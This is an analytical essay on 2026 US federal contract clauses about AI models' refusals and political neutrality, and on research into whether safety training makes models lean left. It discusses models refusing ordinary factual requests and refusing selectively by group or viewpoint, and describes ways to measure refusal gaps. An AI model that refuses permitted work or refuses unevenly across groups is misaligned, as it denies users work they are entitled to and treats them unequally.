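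Perhaps GSA wanted the government, as the customer, to decide which safeguards it would have. The draft's final paragraph gives this reading some support. It let the parties to an individual order agree to revise the licence terms, including the ban, but not the neutrality terms. An agency could therefore have kept a filter, but only if it knew about the filter and wanted it before placing the order. Otherwise, the draft's terms overrode the vendor's policies by default.

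The neutrality terms were softer than the ban on refusals in that contractors had only to make "commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles. However, the draft left out the executive order's exception for judgments that the user prompts or can readily see, and it named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma. A contractor that lost its contract for breaching the principles would also have been liable for reasonable decommissioning costs, whereas the draft attached no such liability to breaking the ban.

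A civil-rights coalition argued in its *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239 7001* (2026) that the ban confused responsible safety guardrails with arbitrary refusals. The criticism is fair, because the draft doesn't define a discretionary policy and so provides no way to distinguish the two. According to the advocacy group ARI, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, also objected, saying the "any lawful use" terms risked "materially compromising" the government's own adoption of AI.

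CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC also objected to the draft's "eyes off" procedures, which limited human review of government data to what was strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. Agencies have good reasons to want this limit, but a vendor that can't look at how a customer uses its model will struggle to enforce a usage policy or notice that the model is malfunctioning. The groups warned of "the worst of both worlds", in which vendors remove safeguards and responsible companies stay away from government work. The draft's text supports the first half of that warning with respect to filters. Nobody can check the second half, because GSA never adopted the draft.

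EFF thought the draft was meant to prevent a repeat of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military and surveillance uses. The timing makes that plausible, but the ban would also have covered refusals that are far more routine.

### The June draft

GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and then published a substantially different clause on 17 June. In its Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA said the issue was complex and that it wanted more feedback before acting.

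*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), a comparison of the drafts from the law firm Jenner & Block, notes that the revised draft dropped both the ban on refusals and the licence for any lawful purpose. The new licence covered the work defined in the contract or order. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), it was also limited to the model's "commercially available features" and functionality. That wording would have helped a vendor whose filter blocked the analyst's request. If the filter is part of the product every customer buys, the government has no obvious right to a version without it.

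By contrast, GSA tightened the neutrality terms. It deleted "commercial efforts", so a contractor would have had to "ensure" that its model complied. It also removed the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion and listed the means a contractor must not use to intentionally embed ideological judgments: training data selection, fine-tuning, reference documents that the model retrieves, system prompts and "other configuration methods".

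Naming fine-tuning matters because much safety training is done that way. In March, a vendor could cite the sentence about retraining when a refusal came from the weights, but that sentence qualified only the ban on refusals and was no defence against the neutrality terms. Under the June draft, it would have mattered little whether a slanted refusal came from a filter, a prompt or the weights.

The model's refusal of the analyst's request isn't slanted, though, and the wording still included "intentionally". If the model declines to summarise slogans from every extremist movement, the vendor can say that its rule is viewpoint-neutral and embeds no partisan judgment. The agency would have a better case if the vendor had trained the model to summarise left-wing slogans and decline only right-wing ones, or the reverse. Against an even-handed refusal, the agency would have to rely on the truth-seeking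 argument that a model shouldn't withhold well-documented facts. A vendor with a duty to "ensure" compliance could not have defended itself by saying that it had made a reasonable commercial effort.

Pullin and colleagues similarly warned that a contractor could no longer excuse a breach by citing its model supplier's practices. They advised contractors to discuss content-moderation policies with their suppliers and to record each time a commercial model declines a query relevant to government work. In a later dispute, the record would be evidence of technical limits the contractor had faced. An agency might also use it to show how often the product had failed to do its job, so a contractor would want to record the cause of each refusal.

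GSA received more than 75 comments in the summer, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). They concentrated on who should be responsible for a model's behaviour. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its own platform, called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform provider to the rule's standards for models it doesn't control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia worried instead that duties would fall on publishers of open models who have no relationship with the government and could not fulfil them.

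A trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, told GSA that contractors who only operate someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The analyst's case supports this. If the analyst reached the model through a contractor's interface, the contractor could rewrite its own system prompt and perhaps ask the developer to change a filter. It could do very little about a refusal trained into the weights except switch to another model. A duty to "ensure" neutrality would have made the contractor responsible for training decisions it had no part in.

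EPIC and its partner advocacy groups were happier than in the spring. They welcomed the stronger privacy terms and the removal of the "all lawful purposes" requirement, but still wanted GSA to delete the neutrality provision, which they said could make models less accurate, reliable and safe. GSA had asked commenters five questions about scope, data ownership, supply-chain roles and foreign control, but did not mention neutrality or refusals in any of them.

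### The final clause

On 28 September 2026 GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from its own acquisition regulation. GSA can apply a deviation without first completing formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes the clause as essentially policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it a formal rule, and says that rulemaking will include another round of public comment.

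The ban on refusals did not return, and most of the neutrality terms disappeared, including the requirement that a model be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and the list of forbidden methods. Mondaq (2026) reports that a single duty replaced them. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and must have it acknowledge uncertainty.

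The new sentence could affect refusals. The March wording required a system to be "truthful in responding" to factual prompts, which applies only when the model answers. The final clause, as FedScoop quotes it, requires the contractor to make reasonable efforts to have the model "respond to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". Read literally, this makes responding part of the duty, and the analyst's request is this kind of prompt. GSA probably did not mean to revive a ban on refusals by shortening a sentence, and a vendor can make reasonable efforts and still have a model that sometimes declines. But an agency that wanted its summary could fairly cite the wording, which covers training as well as filters and prompts.

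The government's other powers changed less, and one of them grew:

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Banned, but no retraining required | No ban | No ban |
| Duty on neutrality or accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | "Ensure" that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
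| Notice of weaker safety guardrails | Within seven days | Within seven days, with allowance for emergencies | Within seven days |
| Suspension of use | Until performance issues are resolved | Until performance issues are resolved | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Contracting officer sets a cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

An official who dislikes a refusal can suspend use of the model "at any time" without showing that the refusal breaches any requirement. Suspension only turns the model off, so it wouldn't get the analyst a summary, but a vendor might loosen a filter to avoid it. The cap on costs favours the vendor because it limits the contractor's liability, which would be at most $500,000 on a $2 million order and about ten cents on xAI's 42-cent deal for Grok.

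GSA also kept its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" using its own benchmarks. The phrase has no agreed meaning. The slogans in the analyst's summary are ideological, but the analyst asked for them. A bare refusal has almost no content, but an evaluator might well count a refusal's added paragraph about the dangers of nationalism as unsolicited ideological content. EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, told Will that testing models for bias was hard to criticise, but that the phrase could become code for deciding that some content is ideological and refusing to work with the company.

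Others were more relieved. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, said the changes reflected how unworkable the neutrality requirement was, technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the clause a significant improvement with less room for political misuse, although he thought an official could still use the accuracy duty to "attempt to force the hand of a vendor". The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but believed several terms might still keep technology companies out of the government market.

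In a brief explanation, a GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency had been highly collaborative and was using the feedback to cut duplicate compliance work, clarify obligations and make the clause commercially workable. This addresses contractors' complaints better than the complaints about safety. It leaves unclear why GSA first wanted to ban refusals and whether it now accepts that vendors may set their own limits.

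The status of the vendor's usage policy is still uncertain. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause still prevails over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service. This was a serious problem in March, when almost any restriction on lawful use conflicted with the ban on refusals. Now that the ban is gone, the clause contains much less that a policy against extremist propaganda could conflict with. The analyst's agency could argue that the policy clashes with the duty to respond to factual prompts, but the vendor's easiest answer would be that summarising slogans isn't propaganda and that its policy allows it, which would turn the dispute into one about a malfunctioning model.

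The neutrality mandate still binds agencies through M-26-04 even though GSA rewrote its own clause, so an agency that buys through GSA may need to add terms that GSA removed. The final clause still requires contractors to supply, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles," but it no longer lists those principles.

### The Pentagon's templates

The Pentagon kept the full principles. John Tenaglia, who directs its contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders a memorandum on 20 October, the day after GSA's clause took effect. According to Harper, the memorandum has three attachments: a form on which the office requesting a model selects what the vendor must disclose, standard language for solicitations, and contract terms. Tenaglia called compliance with the order and M-26-04 mandatory but let the military departments and agencies adapt the wording to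 the risk of each purchase.

None of the reported terms bans refusals based on vendor policy. If the analyst worked at the Pentagon, the department could send the vendor a written notice about the refusal, and the vendor would have 15 business days to respond. It might reply that its filter blocks extremist material from every side and offer to change the setting. The analyst would probably have read the 300 posts by then, so this procedure suits a recurring fault better than an urgent request.

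The department would have other ways to investigate. MeriTalk reports that acquisition officials may ask about content moderation and safeguards, depending on the model's use and risk, and that the principles become material terms of the contract, in line with M-26-04. A refusal that covers every extremist movement would still be a weak basis for action against the vendor under the neutrality principle, for the same reasons as under the June draft. The templates may not apply to some of the Pentagon's most sensitive work, because national security systems are exempt.

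An earlier Pentagon memorandum came closer to GSA's abandoned ban. According to LexBlog, it defined responsible AI partly as AI free of "ideological 'tuning'" and opposed any usage-policy limits beyond those in statute. LexBlog also reported that the department planned contract language permitting "any lawful use". GSA's March draft did not define a discretionary policy, but the memorandum more or less did, as a limit that comes from the vendor and not from the law. That definition covers what the vendor permits, however, and a model trained to refuse would still refuse even if the analyst's vendor waived its usage policy.

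A company that sells one model across the government may now face several standards. The GSA clause requires reasonable efforts at accuracy, the Pentagon's templates contain both principles, and the Department of Energy's clause from May bars default answers that disadvantage any viewpoint. The company can write a different system prompt or filter setting for each customer. But unless it also trains separate versions, every customer will get the same weights, so the strictest contract could shape the safety training for all of them.

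Enforcement had barely begun by the end of October. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* and Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) mention no suspension or termination under the GSA clause. The clause was nine days old when the Legal 500 article appeared. GSA planned to add it to its main schedule of contracts on 6 November. It makes such changes to existing schedule contracts through mass modifications, so many vendors would have come under the clause only after that date. The Pentagon's notices go to individual contractors, and the first disputes over a refusal may never become public.

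## Whether harm avoidance is itself a political position

A vendor facing a complaint about a refusal will usually reply that its model was preventing harm. That reply works only if preventing harm is different from making an ideological judgment. Critics of "woke AI" doubt that it is, and so does Thilo Hagendorff, a University of Stuttgart researcher who wants models to keep their safety training. His paper *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that models trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias", which he considers a good thing.

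### Hagendorff's argument

Alignment means training a model to act on human intentions and values. Developers often sum up the goal as a model that is helpful, harmless and honest. The core of Hagendorff's argument runs as follows:

1. Safety guidelines define harm partly through equality, inclusion and non-discrimination.
2. People on the left hold those values more strongly than people on the right.
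3. Training a model towards those values changes how it answers political questions.
4. An aligned model therefore leans left, and anyone who demands strict neutrality is demanding less alignment.

His examples of such guidelines are policies against hate speech, harassment, misinformation and exclusionary content. He also points out that developers don't instruct their models to honour authority or tradition. Moral psychologists have found that liberals care mostly about harm and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, so the models' answers reflect only some of what a conservative cares about.

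Hagendorff's argument relies on honesty as well as harm avoidance. A model trained to follow the best evidence will contradict people who deny climate change or reject vaccines, and he says such views are more common on the far right. If he is right, the executive order's principles conflict, because truth-seeking would push models to the left, which the neutrality principle would forbid.

He also cites research linking left-leaning people to openness and reflective thinking, and left-leaning governments to less militarisation, lower inequality and longer lives. This is the weakest part of the paper. Even if those findings all hold, they are a reason to prefer left-wing politics, but they don't show that a model trained not to write slurs will acquire left-wing politics. A vendor would be unwise to repeat them to a contracting officer.

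### What Republicans and Democrats want models to refuse

Much safety training has no obvious party. Few voters of any kind want a chatbot to write phishing emails or produce sexual images of children. For YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), 1,133 adult citizens said in January whether publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do various things. These are the percentages who answered that they should not:

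| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit content of children | 95 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| Instructions for or encouragement of self-harm | 89 | 91 | 92 | 89 |
| Instructions for making illegal drugs | 89 | 91 | 88 | 88 |
| Instructions for making weapons | 89 | 80 | 87 | 76 |
| Hate speech against protected groups | 92 | 84 | 94 | 80 |
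| Recommending how people should vote | 74 | 78 | 80 | 75 |

The parties divide over hate speech, as Hagendorff would expect, but the gap is only eight points, and four in five Trump voters want AI tools kept from writing it. The parties differ about as much over instructions for making weapons, and hardly anyone calls a refusal to explain bomb-making ideological. Sex and age matter more than party. Women were ten points more likely than men to oppose AI hate speech, and people over 65 were 17 points more likely than people aged 30 to 44. A gap of eight points does not make a rule partisan, just as the larger gaps by sex and age do not make it a rule for women or older people.

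YouGov did not define hate speech, though, and the agreement might shrink if people had to judge actual sentences. The survey shows that most Republicans accept a rule against hate speech, but they may not accept a particular company's version of it.

People seem to distinguish between correcting bias and promoting a cause. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, asked 1,756 Americans to rate how important various features were when choosing an AI service, on a scale from 1 to 7. Accuracy averaged 6.02, measures against harmful content 5.65, and efforts to reduce bias 5.54. Promoting "positive societal values" and an aspirational view of society averaged only 4.55. Democrats gave all four more weight. The survey ran in the first week of March 2024, shortly after the row over Gemini's pictures, so respondents had a recent example of bias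 reduction gone wrong, yet they rated it almost as highly as measures against harmful content.

Across Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's American and German samples, strong supporters of free speech were slightly more favourable to reducing bias and to safety measures. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected them to be warier of reducing bias. One explanation the researchers suggest is that people don't think of a chatbot's output as somebody's speech.

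Hagendorff could accept all these figures and say that a small difference in values is still a difference. But harm avoidance favours the left only if developers use the left's list of harms. A conservative may regard abortion as the gravest harm, or think that lenient sentencing harms victims of crime. A developer could write those views into its guidelines and get a harm-avoiding model that leaned right. None of the big developers seems to have done so, which makes a left lean likely in practice but not inevitable.

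### Whether training moves models to the left

Hagendorff says political bias appears to enter a model during post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, including fine-tuning on human feedback. Researchers test this by comparing a base model, which has only been pretrained, with a fine-tuned one.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared Americans' answers in opinion polls with those of nine models, some base models and some tuned on human feedback. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) reports that the base models in that study tended to lean right and that fine-tuning shifted them left. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), one of two sources Hagendorff cites for his causal claim, found political preferences only in fine-tuned models. But its author wrote that the analysis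 could not determine whether those preferences came from pretraining or fine-tuning, and warned against treating the results as evidence that companies had deliberately injected them.

Hagendorff's other source supports him better. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) put 89 political statements to 11 models, using 30 versions of each prompt and asking each version three times, for a total of 88,110 answers. They scored each model from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model's left score is the share of left-wing statements it accepts minus the share it rejects, and its right score is calculated the same way from right-wing statements. The final score is the right score minus the left score, divided by two. For example, a model that accepts 70% of left-wing statements and rejects 20% has a left score of 0.5. If it accepts 30% of right-wing statements and rejects 60%,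 its right score is −0.3, and its final score is (−0.3 − 0.5) / 2, or −0.4.

The fine-tuned models leaned left on this measure, and the base models scored near zero with a lot of uncertainty. This difference is weaker evidence for Hagendorff than it seems, because a model that accepted and rejected statements at random would also score about zero, and base models often answer questions incoherently.

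*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) also examined longer, freer text. Rozado compared models' wording with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, had another model judge the politics of their policy recommendations, and measured how positively they wrote about 290 public figures. Base models leaned mildly left on all three measures, and conversational models leaned further left. The base models landed in the centre only on political quizzes. Rozado cautions that incoherent text may make the base models' lean look milder than it is, in which case fine-tuning adds less than the comparison suggests.

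Another possible cause is the text that models learn from. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) classified samples from six training datasets and found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in each, by ratios from 1.66 to 6.29. The study could follow only one model family, OLMo 3, through every stage of training. Its base model already leaned the same way as the finished model across eight policy issues. The example answers used for fine-tuning contained less political material than the pretraining text, but that material leaned more heavily left.

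Ceron and colleagues stress that they found only a correlation, and their evidence covers just eight issues in one model family. Still, their result fits the mild left lean Rozado found in base models better than it fits Hagendorff's account. It also suggests how fine-tuning could strengthen a lean without safety rules, since an example answer about affordable housing can be left-wing without being about harm.

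*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned left most strongly in English, while in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian they were more centrist or right-leaning, depending on the model. This is a further hint that training text affects political lean, since a single set of safety guidelines would not obviously produce that pattern. Another possible explanation is that safety training carries over badly from one language to another.

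The most direct challenge to Hagendorff is Tam's *The Neutral Mask* (2026), which tested one small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to its base and fine-tuned versions. The base model's completions took sides, though not always the same one. It completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but described abortion access as "a right, not a privilege". The fine-tuned model described the Medicare proposal neutrally and listed arguments for and against abortion access.

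Tam had also used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern in the fine-tuned model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Across the 84 prompts, scores on this scale spanned 1.75 in the base model and 0.40 in the fine-tuned one. Because the scale came from the fine-tuned model, the base model's scores can't safely be labelled left or right, but the finished text clearly became more balanced. Fine-tuning had not erased the partisan pattern, and Tam warns that someone could reactivate it, for example by getting the model to infer and amplify a user's party.

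On this evidence, alignment training can teach neutrality, which counts against the claim that the two conflict. Tam suggests that earlier researchers found a left lean because their quizzes forced models to agree or disagree. But Rozado also found the lean in free text, so the quiz format can't be the whole explanation. Most likely, models present both sides when a question leaves room for them and lean left when they have to recommend something. Models' descriptions of their own politics are also unreliable. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that models placed themselves in the centre, while their answers to individual propositions put them on the libertarian left.

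Reward models turn raters' choices into scores, so they should be a good place to look for the effect of raters' values. Fulay and colleagues ran 13,855 pairs of left- and right-wing statements, matched by topic, through three publicly available reward models. All three scored the left-wing statements higher on average, though the right-wing statements scored higher on taxation. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared seven reward models with public opinion surveys and found that they agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education. They agreed less with groups that had more extreme political views. Two of the reward models, UltraRM and one from the OpenAssistant project, appear in both studies, so the same model can appear to favor the left on one test and to be closest to Southerners' opinions on another.

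Fulay and colleagues also tested whether honesty pushes models left. They trained 12 reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using three model sizes and four datasets. Eleven then preferred left-wing political statements, even though the researchers had removed the little political content they found in the data. Hagendorff cites this result and suggests that scientific consensus on matters such as climate explains it. The breakdown by topic doesn't support that explanation. The truth-trained models leaned left most strongly on labour unions, where there is no comparable consensus, and showed no significant extra lean on climate change. Fulay and colleagues left the cause open.

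A shift in a model's outputs after fine-tuning does not by itself show that the training was ideological. Deliberately partisan training can move a model, as Rozado's experimental Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT show. But *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that although fine-tuning changed models' scores, the political content of the fine-tuning data made no difference. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes research in which fine-tuned models favoured female and Black job applicants but disadvantaged applicants with disabilities, with much weaker effects in base models. A developer pursuing a progressive programme would be unlikely to choose that combination.

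Post-training therefore probably strengthens a political lean that many models already have, at least on quizzes and policy recommendations. These studies don't show whether safety training is responsible, because none of them separates it from the rest of post-training. Fulay and colleagues point out that the usual datasets reward helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together. A proper test would fine-tune two copies of the same base model identically, except for leaving the examples about harm out of one copy's training data, and then compare their political leanings.

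Not every model leans left, either. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-played political scenarios and scored them from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39. Grok averaged about −8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and its answers varied far more than those of most other models. Hagendorff could say that Grok is less aligned than the others, and that may be true, but if he treated a right-wing lean as proof of poor alignment, no model could count as evidence against his theory.

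### The case against hate-speech policies

Even if every model showed no lean on any political test, each developer would still have decided which sentences demean a group and applied that decision to millions of people. Users disagree in good faith about whether it is demeaning to write that a religion oppresses women or that a man cannot become a woman. Some find these statements insulting, while others sincerely believe them. OpenAI chose its early raters partly because they flagged sensitive speech as its researchers did, so the raters could not have represented all of these people. A newspaper editor makes similar decisions, but readers can choose from many newspapers, while users have only a handful of leading models.

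Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, concede that societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins, and that scientists' own backgrounds affect where they draw the line. They also describe a libertarian objection, which they don't share, that an AI company shouldn't decide what an adult may ask for, just as nobody expects Microsoft to check Word documents for radical pamphlets.

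The comparison is imperfect because Word doesn't compose the pamphlet. A model is more like a ghostwriter, who is free to turn down a job. But the same model may turn down everyone who asks, not just one client at a time. The objection will also grow stronger as people do more of their writing with AI.

The critics are right that defining demeaning speech takes moral judgment and that developers make that judgment for people who never agreed to it. But a dispute over the rule's boundary does not make the whole rule partisan. A law against torturing dogs is not partisan, for example, even though people disagree about what counts as cruelty to animals.

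This also doesn't mean the government should decide instead. In a poll by FIRE (2026), a free-speech organisation, 72% of Americans worried that politicians might use legal limits on AI content to silence their critics. The question was about laws rather than purchasing rules, but people with that worry might be equally uneasy about an official deciding which refusals are ideological.

### If every contested norm is ideology

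Defenders of safety training can reply that if a contested value judgment is enough to make a rule ideological, the order is ideological too, because it tells developers to prioritise objectivity. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, argues that the order assumes properly designed AI produces neutral truth, and that the administration therefore treats attempts to reduce bias as interference with that truth. Dunivin and colleagues similarly regard ignoring social identity as a choice with consequences, even if it sounds neutral. When they interviewed several chatbots, versions of Claude 3 at first resisted considering identity and stressed treating each person as "a unique individual".

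This is a good answer to anyone who says the order rests on no values, but it helps a vendor less. A government may prefer objectivity to other values when it buys software, and showing that this preference is ideological doesn't make the vendor's refusal less ideological. Contracting officers have to distinguish a model that won't write slurs from one that won't criticise the Democratic Party, and they can't use the word "ideological" to do so if it covers every norm.

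A useful way to judge whether a rule is political is to consider what someone must believe to accept it. A person can accept a rule against ethnic slurs just by believing that people shouldn't be insulted for their ancestry, a belief conservatives and socialists can share. A rule that forbids jokes about women but allows them about men fails this test because it rests on a disputed view of history and power. Some rules will be hard to classify this way, but most refusals to produce slurs will not.

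Hagendorff accepts that harm avoidance is a political position. He says that neutrality is "neither feasible nor desirable" in alignment, because a truly neutral model would be indifferent to harm. A vendor that used his argument would be admitting that its safety training contains political judgments. Its remaining defence would be that it did not bias the model "intentionally", since a company can foresee that its safety rules will tilt some answers without adopting the rules for that purpose.

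### The same methods in a censor's hands

Ball and Hackemann argue mainly that alignment methods work equally well for any purpose. The training that teaches a model to refuse bomb-making instructions can also teach it to refuse questions about a massacre. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half of the prompts it must decline concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Filters can also block political answers. Financial Times journalists watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

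The same techniques can make a model follow whatever line its developer or government prefers, which weakens the claim that alignment must lean left. Hagendorff could reply that a model trained to hide a massacre isn't honest and so isn't aligned in his sense. That is fair, but it means the lean comes from the values someone chose, and someone else could choose different ones.

Ball and Hackemann's warning applies to neutrality mandates as well as to safety training. They list the Trump administration's pressure on companies to remove diversity instructions among attempts to influence models politically. The resemblance to China is limited, since the order covers only federal purchases, and they think the US Constitution would probably prevent the government from imposing censorship on models. But if the government, as a large customer, defines neutrality to suit itself, it is still exerting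 the kind of political influence they describe.

Ball and Hackemann reserve the word "misuse" for alignment that violates internationally recognised human rights, or that serves a few powerful actors at users' expense. A refusal to write ethnic jokes doesn't fit either description well, though a strict libertarian might say it restricts expression. They want alignment research to continue, citing reported suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots and the help that unguarded models could give criminals. Their remedies include independent audits and competition between models with different values. Competition would partly answer the complaint that a few companies decide for everyone, but it requires companies to be free to set different limits. A strict neutrality rule would discourage this if vendors applied it to all their products.

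### Two models

Two hypothetical models differ only in which groups they refuse to demean. The uniform model refuses to write demeaning content about any group. The selective model refuses only when the group is a minority, and will write a page of insults about white people or Christians.

Hagendorff would have trouble calling the uniform model left-wing, because it protects evangelical Christians as fully as Muslims. Even if liberals care more about such rules, the bias would be slight, since 84% of Republicans want AI tools kept from writing hate speech against protected groups. The selective model suits his thesis better, and he might defend it by arguing that insults do more damage to people with less power. But harm avoidance alone doesn't require the selective model, since the uniform model refuses everything the selective one does and more. He would need a further view about social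 power to prefer the selective model, and a developer could leave that view out.

A supporter of the neutrality mandate has to object to the selective model, because it treats requests for insults differently depending on the group, as Gemini did with requests to celebrate white people's achievements. The uniform model is harder to object to. Someone who calls it ideological too must say what a neutral model would do instead, and the obvious answer is to insult every group on request. But a model that did so would also treat groups alike, so preferring it to the uniform model means taking a position on how much unrestricted speech is worth, which the order does not do.

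Free-speech critics who object to refusals as such should prefer the selective model to the uniform one, because it refuses fewer requests. Most critics would surely reject that conclusion, because they usually object to unfairness as well as censorship. A developer can make the selective model fair by adding refusals, but reducing censorship requires removing them.

Anyone who thinks that all norms are ideological must call both models ideological. To explain why the selective model seems worse, they would have to appeal to equal treatment, which is also ideological on their view.

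The uniform model also involves judgment. Suppose one user asks it for a sermon on why gay marriage is sinful, and another asks for an essay on why such sermons are bigoted. Many gay readers would find the sermon demeaning, and many conservative Christians would say the same of the essay. The developer can claim to treat the groups alike if the model writes both or declines both. If it writes only one, it behaves like the selective model, regardless of its written policy.

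## Testing whether refusals treat groups and viewpoints equally

An agency could tell a model that refuses uniformly from one that refuses selectively by asking each to insult a range of groups and counting the refusals for each group. It would not have to decide whose values are right. Equal treatment is therefore the most usable test for telling a safety rule from a political one. Other tests require an official to find out what a developer intended or to decide which values belong to the left, but counting refusals requires only access to the model and a list of requests. The test also fits the White House's complaint about a one-sided refusal.

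Unequal refusals don't prove a breach of the neutrality principle, because a breach also requires intent, but they give the vendor something specific to explain. A vendor whose model treats both sides alike has a strong answer to a charge of favouritism.

### The refusal gap

A paired-prompt test compares a model's answers to two requests that differ only in the group or viewpoint named. The refusal gap is the model's refusal rate for one side minus its rate for the other.

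The following example is invented. An agency writes 400 requests for mocking limericks about Democratic politicians and 400 matching requests about Republican ones. The model declines 60 of the limericks about Democrats (15%) and 36 of those about Republicans (9%), so the gap is 6 percentage points. Because another set of 400 requests would have given a slightly different result, the agency also needs a margin of error. If p is the refusal rate on each side and n the number of requests, the usual 95% interval is

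gap ± 1.96 × √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

Here the margin is about 4.5 points, so the interval runs from about 1.5 to 10.5. It excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. With 100 requests per side and the same rates, the margin is about 9 points and the interval runs from −3 to 15, which is compatible with a large gap, no gap, or a small gap in the other direction. At these rates, the agency needs roughly 225 requests per side for the interval to exclude zero.

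The formula assumes that the requests are independent. If an agency writes 40 limerick requests per side and sends each one ten times, its 400 answers per side don't come from 400 independent requests. If the model always treats the same request the same way, the repeats add no information, and the interval widens to between −8 and 20.

Matching, by contrast, narrows the interval, because some topics are touchy whichever party the limerick mocks. Suppose the model declined both limericks in 30 of the 400 pairs, only the one about Democrats in another 30, and only the one about Republicans in 6. The totals are still 60 and 36, but a calculation that uses the pairs gives an interval of about 3 to 9 percentage points.

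A single pair of screenshots proves very little. If a model declines 12% of requests on each side, and chance decides each refusal separately, it will answer one request and decline its partner in about a fifth of pairs, so anyone looking for such a pair will soon find one. Large tests carry a similar risk, because an agency that compares 20 pairs of groups should expect about one 95% confidence interval to exclude zero even if the model treats every group alike.

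### How OpenAI and Anthropic count refusals

Both companies treat some refusals as a form of political bias, though they measure them differently.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October of that year, describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, running from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to charged conservative wording. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five kinds of bias:

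- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side of an issue where several legitimate views exist;
- declining a political question without a valid justification under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models.

OpenAI's older models had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Refusals were among the rarest forms of bias. Biased responses mostly voiced opinions, covered issues unevenly or escalated the user's language. Strongly charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but it attributed this partly to how seldom people ask politically slanted questions. The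 estimate is therefore weak evidence of how the models answer such questions.

The phrase "valid justification" is the weak point in a dispute under the neutrality mandate, because OpenAI counts a refusal as biased only if its own rules don't support it. That is a sensible way to find over-refusal, but the contracting officer wants to know whether the rules themselves are one-sided. If a developer's rules required a model to decline jokes about women but tell jokes about men, a measure built this way would record no political refusals.

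The five versions of each question also differ in more than political slant. On immigration, the mildly liberal version is about conservatives' motives for opposing immigrants coming over the southern border, while the mildly conservative one is about the biggest costs of an open border. The versions resemble what real users type, as OpenAI intended, but a difference in refusals between them could come from the subject of the question as easily as from its politics.

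Anthropic's test is closer to the limerick example. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests across 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories and jokes. One pair concerned Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers on even-handedness (whether both answers are equally helpful, deep and well supported), opposing perspectives (whether an answer acknowledges the other side) and refusal rate.

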